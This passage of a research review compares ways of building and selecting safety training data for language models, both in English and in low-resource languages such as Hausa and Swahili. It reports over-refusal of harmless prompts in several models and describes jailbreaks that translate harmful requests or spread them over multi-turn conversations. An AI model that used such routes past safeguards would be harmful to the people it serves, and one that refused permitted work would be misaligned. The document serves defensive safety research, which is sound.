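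In a later comparison, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* also found a modest advantage. For each of 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, it sampled 50 of the model's own answers and picked a pair from them, then compared DPO on these pairs with DPO on the dataset's own pairs. With the new pairs, the rate of harmful responses on AdvBench was 58.1% instead of 66.3% for Alpaca and 3.5% instead of 7.6% for Vicuna. Mistral's rate was close to zero with either set. Further fine-tuning on harmless instructions undid much of the safety training in all three models. The new pairs then had an advantage of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points on each model, smaller than before for Alpaca and Vicuna but larger for Mistral.

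When all 50 answers to a prompt are safe, this recipe marks an unhelpful one as rejected. If all 50 are also helpful, it rejects the one with the lowest combined score for safety and helpfulness. Such a pair mostly trains the model to be more helpful. That may be a good use of the prompt, but it adds no example of an unsafe answer to avoid, so the number of pairs again overstates the amount of safety data.

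The opposite problem arises in areas where the model fails. The recipe drops any prompt for which the model gave no safe answer, and those may be the prompts that targeted augmentation was meant to add. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to keep such prompts, which they used when training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model. They instruct the model to refuse, record its refusal as the chosen response, and leave the instruction out of the training pair.

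They had first tried refusals written by people. The model assigned their wording a low probability, and training on them raised the refusal rate and made the model lose other abilities. Training on the model's own refusals did not have these effects, though the report gives no figures. The low probability is a plausible explanation, because learning unfamiliar text requires a larger change to the model. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compared a stock refusal with natural responses written for each of four harmful prompts, and measured a gradient at the output layer eight times as large for the stock refusal.

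In that study's SFT experiments, safety training on natural responses also held up better than training on stock refusals. After further training on harmless data, Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful responses rose from 35% to 61% if it had been trained on natural responses, and from 42% to 80% if it had been trained on stock refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest was similar for both. The natural responses came from a related model prompted to explain the harm, which suggests that another model's answer can work if it addresses the particular request and its wording is close to what the trained model would write.

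The best source of responses may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that DPO needs different kinds of responses at different stages of alignment, so results from models just after SFT may not hold later in training.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) builds its safety pairs by having a judge model score several of the model's own answers from 1 to 5, then pairing the best with the worst. The best must score above 3 and beat the worst by at least one point, which removes pairs with no clear difference in safety. The recipe also drops any pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model can't learn to prefer an answer for its length. A one-line refusal therefore can't be paired with a page of harmful instructions, and the chosen response has to be a fuller answer.

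## Selecting safety examples against drawing them at random: DataRx and behaviour-aware sampling

Generating new examples usually changes several things at once, as in the tests of TRIDENT and PDPS. A team that selects from a fixed pool can compare examples chosen by a rule with a random draw of the same size from the same source, with responses written in the same way. Any difference between the trained models is then much easier to trace to the choice of examples.

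Most experiments of this kind address a narrower question than the red-teaming studies. Fine-tuning a chat model on an ordinary task such as mathematics can weaken its refusals, even when the task data contain nothing harmful. A developer can limit the damage by mixing some safety examples into the task data, and the question is which ones to use. These examples are meant to preserve safe behaviour the model already has, so a selection rule that works here may not be the best one for teaching that behaviour initially.

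### Balanced categories and clear refusals

Pham and colleagues drew their safety examples from a pool of 2,483 instruction–response pairs and compared random draws with several selection rules, which they call *behaviour-aware sampling*. The pool is a mixture, and a classifier sorted it into four types:

- refusals of harmful instructions
- safe answers that engage with a harmful instruction
- needless refusals of harmless instructions
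- helpful answers to harmless instructions

The researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time, with ten random draws for each type. Refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most. They also had a language model label every pair by harm category. Under their main rule, they sample equal numbers at random from each category, and a stricter version samples only refusals of harmful instructions. The harm score in the table runs from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe), and the attack success rate (ASR) is measured on disguised prompts in SALAD-Bench.

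| Safety examples | Harm score: random | Balanced | Balanced refusals | ASR: random | Balanced | Balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 10.5% | 10.7% | 9.8% |
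| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

With no safety examples, the harm score was 2.37 and the ASR about 58%. Balancing the categories lowered the ASR by only 1 to 4 points at budgets up to 250, and the random results at 100 and 150 examples varied by more than 3 points between draws. Restricting the examples to refusals often lowered the ASR more. At 100 examples, this restriction accounts for 5.6 of the 7.3 points by which balanced refusals beat a random draw. This part of the gain comes from selecting for a type of response, so it provides little evidence about whether covering more kinds of harm makes a model safer.

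The advantage of balanced refusals seems to hold for other models. They gave harm scores 3% to 17% lower than random draws in all eight comparisons on four further models, at 50 and 100 examples.

Two other rules were less dependable. One picks the refusals closest to the centre of each category in an embedding space. With 350 examples it left an ASR of 15.2%, worse than random, perhaps because the most typical examples resemble one another. The other picks refusals similar to labelled examples from another dataset. It produced the study's headline figure, a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 100 selected examples compared with no safety data. But 100 random examples gave a 22% reduction, and at 150 examples the same rule was barely better than random (1.44 against 1.48). The abstract and the version that Pham, Thalanki and colleagues published as *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025)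 both give the added data as 0.05% of the training set, but 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5%.

Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose noticeably as the number of safety examples grew, while the gains in safety flattened. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend small, well-chosen sets. The advice is sensible if a small selected set causes fewer wrongful refusals than a larger random set that makes the model equally safe, but they don't make this comparison. Their filter could raise or lower over-refusal, since it removes both needless refusals and helpful answers to harmless instructions from the pool.

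### Measuring what the model is missing

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) select examples according to what the target model gets wrong. They first ran a test on harmful prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset. They separated the prompts a model refused from those it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal so that only the prompts differed. On all three models they tried, training on the failed prompts led to a lower ASR than training on the refused ones. A random draw would contain both kinds of prompt, so the advantage over random selection should be smaller.

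DataRx replaces this two-way split with a score. It starts from 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful instructions, and averages the model's internal activations over each group to get two centres at every layer $\ell$, $C^{\text{ref}}_\ell$ and $C^{\text{comp}}_\ell$. For any instruction and response, with activations $h_\ell$ at the last token, the refusal score is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell, C^{\text{ref}}_\ell\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell, C^{\text{comp}}_\ell\big)\Big],$$

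where $L$ is the number of layers. The model then answers each candidate instruction $x$ itself, and DataRx ranks the candidates by the gap

$$R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}})$$

between the dataset's safe answer and the model's own. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the safe answer scored 0.140 and the model's own −0.100, a gap of 0.240. For one about robbing the Louvre, the model had already refused, and the gap was −0.024.

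The score measures how much an answer resembles a refusal, which isn't quite the same as how safe it is. In another top-ranked example, the model's own answer opens by advising against insulting people's appearance, yet the gap is still 0.239. Ranking by this score could therefore favour examples that replace mild discouragement with a flat refusal.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 each time. They drew the safety examples from either Aegis or BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers with safety labels. The table gives the ASR averaged over three sets of harmful prompts and all seven tasks. "Balanced refusals" is the rule from Pham and colleagues.

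| Pool and model | No safety data | Random | Balanced refusals | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Aegis, Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 32.9% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 27.9% | 13.7% |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| BeaverTails, Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% |

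DataRx beat the random draw in 41 of the 42 combinations of pool, model and task. The study does not report how much results vary between draws, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

The largest gaps come from BeaverTails, where adding random examples made every model less safe than adding no safety data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to noise in the pool. One of their low-ranked examples supports this explanation. It asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer starts to help. A selection method can therefore beat random sampling from such a pool by doing little more than avoiding the bad answers.

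The balanced refusals are a fairer comparison than the random draw, because DataRx is also limited to refusals of harmful instructions and the random draw is not. They achieve about half to nine tenths of DataRx's improvement over random selection. On Aegis, the cleaner pool, DataRx improves on them by 1 to 3 points. Rewriting random Aegis examples to match the style of the task data did about as well as DataRx on Mistral, with an ASR of 30.1%, but not as well on the other two models.

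Selection also did little for some tasks. After Mistral was fine-tuned on code, its ASR was 81.9% with no safety data, 80.7% with random Aegis examples and 68.3% with DataRx. After fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the figures were 77.1%, 15.7% and 3.0%.

A separate experiment tested what the model's own answer adds to the score by selecting the top 100 examples under two rules. One rule ranked candidates only by how strongly the safe answer refused, and the other used the full gap. On Mistral, using the full gap lowered the average ASR from 4.67% to 1.76% with Aegis and from 45.36% to 40.22% with BeaverTails. Across the three models and two pools, the benefit of knowing where the model fails was between 0.9 and 5.1 points. Both rules select examples, so these results don't compare selection with random sampling.

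DataRx also works on pools of generated examples. When the candidates came from another method, GR-SAP, selecting with DataRx instead of at random lowered the ASR from 12.0% to 3.4% on Llama 3, from 10.0% to 4.7% on Qwen and from 53.7% to 50.3% on Mistral. The Llama figures may be unreliable, because the paper's text instead reports averages over the three models as the Llama results, and the same table lists Llama results for Aegis and BeaverTails that disagree with the main comparison.

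Accuracy on the seven tasks stayed within about two points whichever safety examples the researchers used. A more likely drawback is that the model refuses more harmless questions. When the researchers varied the share of safety data in mathematics fine-tuning, a lower ASR generally came with more over-refusal on XSTest. The main comparison has no over-refusal figures, so some of DataRx's advantage over random selection may come from refusing more harmless questions, as happened when Gupta and colleagues trained on a model's worst failures.

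### An earlier experiment with failed prompts

In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) had already trained a model on its own failures, in the more usual setting of preference training. They gave 9,000 harmful prompts to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and kept about 1,500 that drew harmful responses. Training on these raised the model's harmlessness score from 60.99% to 73.90%.

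The score averages two kinds of test. The share of harmless responses to dangerous prompts rose from 62.9% to 88.8%, while performance on questions about bias, ethics and toxicity stayed at 59%. A score for general helpfulness rose from 11.0 to 14.4.

The researchers did not train on a random 1,500 of the 9,000 prompts, so we can't tell whether choosing failures helped. Much of the gain came from their new training loss, BFPO, since ordinary DPO on the same data reached only 66.83%. BFPO suits failed prompts because both of the model's answers may be harmful. DPO still treats one of them as "chosen", whereas BFPO's labels favour the more helpful answer if it is safe and the less helpful one if both are unsafe.

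### Choosing pairs that pull in different directions

A pool can also contain thousands of good examples that all teach the same thing. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) looks for preference pairs that teach different things, without checking where the model fails. It represents each pair by the difference between the model's activations for the chosen and rejected responses, which approximates the direction in which DPO will push the model. It then measures each difference along the main directions found in the largest dataset and any directions specific to the pair's own dataset.

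The selection rule builds a matrix with entries $L_{ij} = q_i q_j K_{ij}$, where $q_i$ is the strength of pair $i$ and $K_{ij}$ is close to 1 when pairs $i$ and $j$ are alike. It adds pairs one at a time, mainly according to how much each raises the logarithm of the determinant. For two pairs, the determinant is

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - K_{12}^2).$$

If the pairs are identical, this value is zero, however strong they are. At a similarity of 0.9, it is 19% of the value for two unrelated pairs of the same strength.

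The pool combined five public datasets with 259,000 pairs. The table gives the average ASR over four sets of attacks after DPO on 10,000 or 30,000 of these pairs.

| Selection | Llama 3.2 3B, 10,000 | 30,000 | Gemma 3 1B, 10,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.1% | 18.9% | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| Clustering (k-means) | 9.3% | 10.2% | 28.7% | 25.2% |
| DOG-DPO without the diversity term | 9.2% | 3.9% | 27.3% | 23.1% |
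| DOG-DPO | 4.4% | 3.4% | 23.5% | 22.8% |

Before this training, the ASR was 25.4% for Llama and 38.5% for Gemma. Training on all 259,000 pairs lowered it to 2.3% for Llama and 25.6% for Gemma, so on Gemma the selected 30,000 worked slightly better than the whole pool.

These large advantages over random selection did not come from refusing more harmless questions. With 30,000 pairs, Llama wrongly refused 15.7% of XSTest's harmless questions after DOG-DPO and 16.0% after random selection. For Gemma, the figures were 22.3% and 24.4%.

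It is less clear that coverage of directions is the reason. One dataset supplies half of the pool, while Egida, the dataset built specifically for resisting jailbreaks, supplies 2.5%. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would contain only about 250 from Egida, and a selection rule that takes more of them should do better on jailbreak tests whether or not it covers more directions. Drawing at random but equally from each dataset would be an easy way to check this, but the study doesn't include it.

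Random selection already worked well on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. It cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak search, from 81.7% to 6.5%, and DOG-DPO cut it to 0.2%. The paper's "430×" improvement is relative to the untrained model. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 7.0% for random selection and 3.5% for DOG-DPO, a difference of seven prompts out of 200.

### How the advantage changes with the budget

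Pham and colleagues found that balanced refusals lowered ASR by about 7 points more than random draws did at 100 and 150 examples, but by less than one point more at 350 and above. A larger random draw contains more of the useful examples, and both rates approach a floor.

The benefit of selection is steadier when measured in examples saved, at roughly a quarter for budgets of 50 to 250. By interpolation between the random results, 150 balanced refusals did as well as about 205 random examples, and 250 did as well as about 315. The saving is worthwhile when an expert must write each example, but probably not when the pool is free and the added training costs little.

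Once the budget equals the pool, every selection rule picks the same examples, so none has an advantage. The advantage can disappear at a smaller budget if the model learns little from the remaining examples. In the easier half of the pool that Gupta and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B, 76% of the prompts had produced a harmful answer in at most three of 64 tries. On their smaller model, training without harmless prompts brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.1% with the hardest half and 0.9% with a random half, so selection had almost no room to improve on random choice.

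DOG-DPO's lead over random selection stayed at about 15 points on Llama and 8 on Gemma when the number of pairs rose from 10,000 to 30,000. Tripling the random draw barely helped, as one would expect if most of the extra pairs repeat the others. But the benefit of the diversity term shrank from 4.8 points to 0.5 on Llama and from 3.8 to 0.4 on Gemma. A rule that ignores similarity also ends up with a varied set when it can select more pairs.

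The same pattern appears outside safety. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, selected between 500 and 10,000 training examples for tasks such as mathematics and coding. Targeted selection usually beat random selection at small budgets, but random draws often matched or beat popular methods as the budget grew. The best method also depended on the pool of examples. Closeness to the target task, measured with text embeddings, hardly predicted how much the selected examples would reduce the model's loss on that task, while closeness measured with the gradients the examples produce predicted it well.

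*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) found that rules for selecting fine-tuning data also had their largest side effects, such as changes in a model's wordiness and sycophancy, when they selected little data.

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection brought no consistent gain in online DPO because the model's fresh answers are so informative that random pairs work well. Selection made the largest difference on BeaverTails, which is close to the opposite case because it is a fixed pool with many bad answers.

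## Adding safety data in languages that have little of it

A selection rule can only choose among existing examples, and many languages have hardly any. Languages are also the easiest areas to define, since counting the prompts in Hausa is straightforward, while the line between fraud and bad financial advice is debatable.

Such a count can still mislead if it covers a whole multilingual collection, so *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* examines 20 datasets one language at a time, for Hausa, Swahili and French. In the table, "native" means people wrote the text in that language, and "adapted" means native speakers reworked a translation to suit their culture.

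| Harm category | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Some native | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Machine-written or translated | Native | Translated only |

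Swahili has native data in four categories, as many as French, so the gaps don't depend only on how much text exists in a language. It has misinformation data because researchers collected posts about an election.

Developers can often use less of these datasets than the advertised sizes suggest. One Swahili resource contains 101,014 labelled items, but it merges three older collections, and the same pool of tweets appears in four datasets. One Hausa dataset has 986 prompts according to its paper, but only 300 are available. Another project translated the same English policy documents into Swahili and Hausa and set a pass mark of 70 for translation quality. The Swahili documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37, but the project released both.

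### How far safety drops outside English

Translating a harmful request into a language with little training data used to be an easy way past a model's safeguards. The audit cites a 2023-era model that gave unsafe responses to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili. In a 2026 retest, also cited in the audit, Marx and Dunaiski found that newer commercial models mostly withstood single translated messages, but conversations over several turns still drew harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

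Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured the gap for single messages to open-weight models. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and produced versions in 60 languages. Some versions mention local groups, places or events. The table gives the ASR and refusals of harmless prompts built from the same sentences.

| Model | ASR, English original | ASR, translated | ASR, with local details | Over-refusal |
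|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

Olmo appears perfectly safe in English but fails about one time in seven in other languages. Llama does worse in English than in other languages, and Qwen does almost equally well in both. A shortage of data in a language is therefore a reason to test a model in that language, but it doesn't prove that the model fails there. Comparing the columns doesn't completely isolate the effect of language, because the translated prompts also differ from the originals in wording.

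### Templates with slots for the harmful words

Most capable models refuse to translate or rewrite harmful prompts, which makes it hard to produce safety data in bulk. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid this by taking the harmful words out first. Their pipeline, MSafeTemp, works as follows:

1. Gemma 4 31B finds the words that make an English prompt harmful and replaces each with a labelled slot, such as one for an illicit substance. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template still makes sense.
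2. Gemma translates the text around the slots, and the second model checks the translation. Two paraphrases bring the total to three templates for each prompt and language.
3. Gemma fills each template with up to five sets of harmful terms, written directly in the target language.
4. It also fills the slots with harmless terms, which gives benign prompts with nearly the same wording.
5. For some templates, it swaps in a real local group, institution or event from a "cultural card", a list that Gemma wrote for that language and a Gemini model checked.

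The second model then checks that each finished prompt is fluent and has kept its intended meaning.

The pipeline produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English prompts. That is roughly 16 versions of each English prompt per language, so the data cover many more languages but few new kinds of harm. If the English prompts don't include a particular scam, the Hausa ones probably won't either. The local details add some new content, but they appear in only about 5% of the prompts.

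Safety experts who are native or fluent speakers made 600 judgements across 11 of the languages. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. Some refusals counted as over-refusal may therefore be reasonable.

It is also unclear how much the local details contribute. When only the terms changed, local and generic ones elicited unsafe answers about equally often, but often on different requests. Of the requests that worked with either kind of term, only 40% to 45% worked with both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local details expose failures that translation misses. However, swapping one generic term for another can also change the outcome, and 60% to 100% of unsafe answers came from templates that worked with only some of their terms. Comparing two sets of generic terms would show how much of the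 difference is specific to local ones.

### Training on 44 languages

The researchers first trained each model with SFT on refusals of the harmful prompts and useful answers to the benign ones, mixed with general instructions. Gemma wrote these answers and GPT-OSS-120B checked them. The researchers then sampled new answers from each trained model, formed preference pairs and applied DPO. Using the model's own answers avoids the problems that another model's answers can cause in DPO.

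The table shows the results for four instruction-tuned models on the HarmBench prompts, averaged over languages, and their scores in mathematics (GSM8K).

| Model | ASR: before | After SFT | After DPO | Over-refusal: before | After SFT | After DPO | GSM8K: before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 80.2% | 72.4% |
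| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 83.0% | 76.2% |

Apertus 8B, an open model from a Swiss research initiative, became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. DPO reduced the over-refusal, since SFT alone had made it slightly worse. Starting from the base version of Apertus, before any instruction tuning, gave almost the same ASR (1.5%) and over-refusal rate (7.7%).

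The tradeoff was much worse for Olmo, whose wrongful refusals rose from under 3% to almost 20%. All four models also lost between 7 and 16 points in mathematics, and Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the quality of their general instruction data is the cause. MMLU scores held steady for Apertus 8B but fell by more than eight points for Llama.

The same pipeline generated the training and test prompts, though from different English requests. Gains on outside tests are smaller and less consistent. On the human-written Aya red-teaming prompts, the attack success rate for Apertus 8B fell from 0.7% to 0.1%. On PolyTox, a multilingual toxicity test, its score for unsafe output rose from 4.7% to 5.8%. Llama's score also rose, while those of the other two models fell.

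Languages missing from the training data improved nearly as much as those included. This is encouraging for the many languages that nobody will ever cover, but it also means the training may not have needed all 44 languages. The main results compare each trained model with its untrained version, not with one trained on the same number of English prompts or plain translations. They therefore show that the data work, but not that the templates or the choice of languages caused the improvement.

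### Perfect refusal rates from a model that can't write Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, compared two grades of Hausa data. They used Google Translate to translate 10,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. For 3,000 pairs, the *gold* set, people then corrected the grammar, restored harmful meanings that the translation had softened, adjusted the level of formality and replaced Western details with local ones. The other 7,000, the *silver* set, were left unedited. The comparison is therefore between edited and unedited translations, with no text originally written in Hausa.

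The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and tested it on 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts, with Gemini as the judge. Quality and helpfulness scores run from 0 to 1, with a middling answer scoring 0.5.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT on gold | 100% | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
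| SFT on gold and silver | 100% | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT and DPO on gold | 100% | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT and DPO on gold and silver | 100% | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The judge rated 96.2% of the refusals in the first row as low quality, and many aren't refusals at all, so the row's apparently excellent safety record is misleading. When someone asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untrained model gave a muddled description of the shop. The judge's only other option was "unsafe", so nonsense counted as a refusal. The model may have failed to understand the question. If so, it would become more dangerous as its Hausa improved.

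Adding the silver data clearly helped SFT. Wrongful refusals fell from 40.5% to 24.5%, and refusals of harmful requests became more fluent. But the silver data also more than tripled the size of the training set. The experiment didn't include a model trained on 3,000 silver pairs alone, so it can't show how much the human editing helped. It does show that a team with a small edited set can benefit from also training on the unedited remainder.

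The silver data made almost no difference after DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that both responses in each silver pair are safe, so the pairs carry little information about what to avoid. Softened translations would have this effect, because a harmful answer that loses its meaning in Hausa no longer works as a rejected response.

They also conclude that DPO teaches the model when to refuse, since wrongful refusals fell to 11%. The published examples suggest instead that refusals fell because the model was writing nonsense, which rarely contains an explicit refusal. After DPO on the gold data, the model answered one harmful prompt in nearly the same broken Hausa as the untrained model, and its scores are close to the untrained model's in every column. DPO seems to have erased what SFT taught, or perhaps it didn't start from the SFT model as intended.

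The judge also rated two of the trained models "helpful" for fluent, confident but false answers about *dahu*, a millet dish, which one of them described as an organisation that looks after animals. The gains from SFT are therefore mainly in writing plausible Hausa.

### The opposite score for the same kind of answer

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the opposite scoring rule, counting both unsafe and invalid responses as successful attacks. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe or invalid, where "invalid" covers nonsense and irrelevant text. Under this rule, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which had a perfect refusal rate in the Hausa study, had an attack success rate of 99% in Swahili. The two studies also used different languages and prompts, but the difference in scoring probably explains most of the contrast. Safety reports for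 languages with little safety data need separate figures for refusals, harmful answers and nonsense.

The study's baselines also show how unevenly safety training can spread. All the training prompts were in English, Chinese, Arabic or Bengali. GPT-4o wrote the responses for SFT and DPO in the language of each prompt. The table gives the ASR on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers checked in each of ten languages. Italian, Javanese and Swahili were not in the training data.

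| Model and training | Arabic | Bengali | Italian | Javanese | Swahili | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, none | 12.7% | 22.2% | 14.0% | 19.7% | 94.9% | 21.7% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 8.9% | 6.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 8.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 23.2% | 94.9% | 19.5% |
| Self-distillation | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 16.8% | 67.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 11.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% | 39.4% | 69.5% | 21.2% |
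| SFT | 11.1% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 50.8% | 8.5% |
| DPO | 9.2% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% | 8.4% |
| Self-distillation | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

SFT lowered Qwen3's average from 21.68% to 17.08%, but the results varied widely by language. The rate worsened from 19.68% to 35.87% in Javanese and stayed near 95% in Swahili, while the average across the other eight languages improved from 12.8% to 4.8%.

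The loss in Javanese may not be general. On a second set of 500 prompts, translated from PKU-SafeRLHF, SFT lowered the Javanese rate slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%. Qin and colleagues report that invalid answers were negligible outside Swahili on the Qwen models, which would mean that most MultiJail failures in Javanese were harmful answers. But they separate unsafe from invalid answers only for their own method, so some of the increase after SFT could still come from invalid answers.

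With Llama, by contrast, training in the same four languages cut the Javanese rate from 39.4% to 6.3%, but SFT also lowered the model's accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU from 48.2% to 17.7%. That loss is too large for the safety gain to be useful. DPO did less damage, leaving accuracy at 41.5%.

### Copying the model's own English judgement

Qin and colleagues propose *multilingual self-distillation*, which needs translated prompts but no written responses. It uses two copies of one model. The student receives only a prompt in, say, Bengali. The teacher receives the same prompt, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. This gives the teacher access to the model's stronger English safeguards. On MultiJail, Qwen3's attack success rate was 21.7% with the prompt alone and 5.7% with the English version and instruction added.

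Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's at each token. In the version shown in the table, the student writes a response $y$ of $L$ tokens, and the loss is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $x$ is the Bengali prompt, $x_{\text{en}}$ the English one, $c$ the instruction, $p_\theta$ the student and $p_T$ the teacher, whose weights stay frozen. The weight $w_t$ is large where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's preferred token a low probability. Such tokens often decide whether the response becomes a refusal. Setting all the weights equal raised the average ASR on MultiJail from 10.0% to 11.1% for Qwen3 and from 2.0% to 3.3% for Llama, so most of the benefit comes from the teacher's extra information.

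Self-distillation led to a lower average attack success rate (ASR) than SFT and DPO on both models, and Llama kept its MMLU accuracy. The method worked much less well when the teacher was shown a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and the instruction. With that change, Llama's ASR was 11.6% and its MMLU accuracy dropped to 18.6%.

Self-distillation saves money on responses but takes longer to train. GPT-4o's responses cost an estimated $650 for SFT and $1,200 for the preference methods. One pass of self-distillation on Qwen3 took 3.0 hours on a single GPU, compared with 1.1 for SFT and 1.6 for DPO. When each method had only 30 minutes, self-distillation still had a lower average ASR (11.0%) than SFT (18.3%) or DPO (20.5%).

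After self-distillation, Qwen3's combined rate of unsafe and invalid answers in Swahili was still 67.6%, but invalid answers made up 61 points of that and unsafe answers fewer than 7. Self-distillation can transfer a judgement from English, but it can't teach the model a language it barely knows. In a published example, the untrained model misread a prompt about selling someone for sex as a question about paying for a wedding. The trained model recognised the harm when it reasoned in English, but then produced incoherent Swahili.

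### English alone against twelve European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested transfer from English more directly. Its dataset, RefusEU, has 2,889 training preference pairs in each of 12 European languages. Language models wrote the prompts in each language, using Rainbow Teaming's attack styles and Llama Guard's 14 harm categories. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, and a version of it with the safeguards removed wrote the harmful answers.

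The study applied DPO to two Llama models whose refusal behavior others had already removed. The "smaller" languages in the table are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more data than Hausa.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B: larger languages | 8B: smaller | 70B: larger | 70B: smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
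| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone isn't enough and report that the balanced set of twelve languages worked best for both models. Their figures support this only for the 70B model. On the 8B model, training on English alone gave a lower ASR in the smaller languages than training on all twelve languages, with a twelfth of the data. The difference in dataset size also weakens the 70B result, because a model trained on 34,668 English pairs might have done better than one trained on 2,889.

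Further runs on the 8B model give a fairer test because each used a single language and the same number of pairs. Training and testing in the same smaller language gave an average ASR of 4.0%, while training in English gave 3.3% across the same six tests. Training in English worked better for Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian, and training in the language itself worked better for Czech and Slovenian. Training in one language also helped in related ones. After training in Czech, ASR was 3.9% in Polish, another Slavic language, and 16.1% in Lithuanian, a Baltic language.

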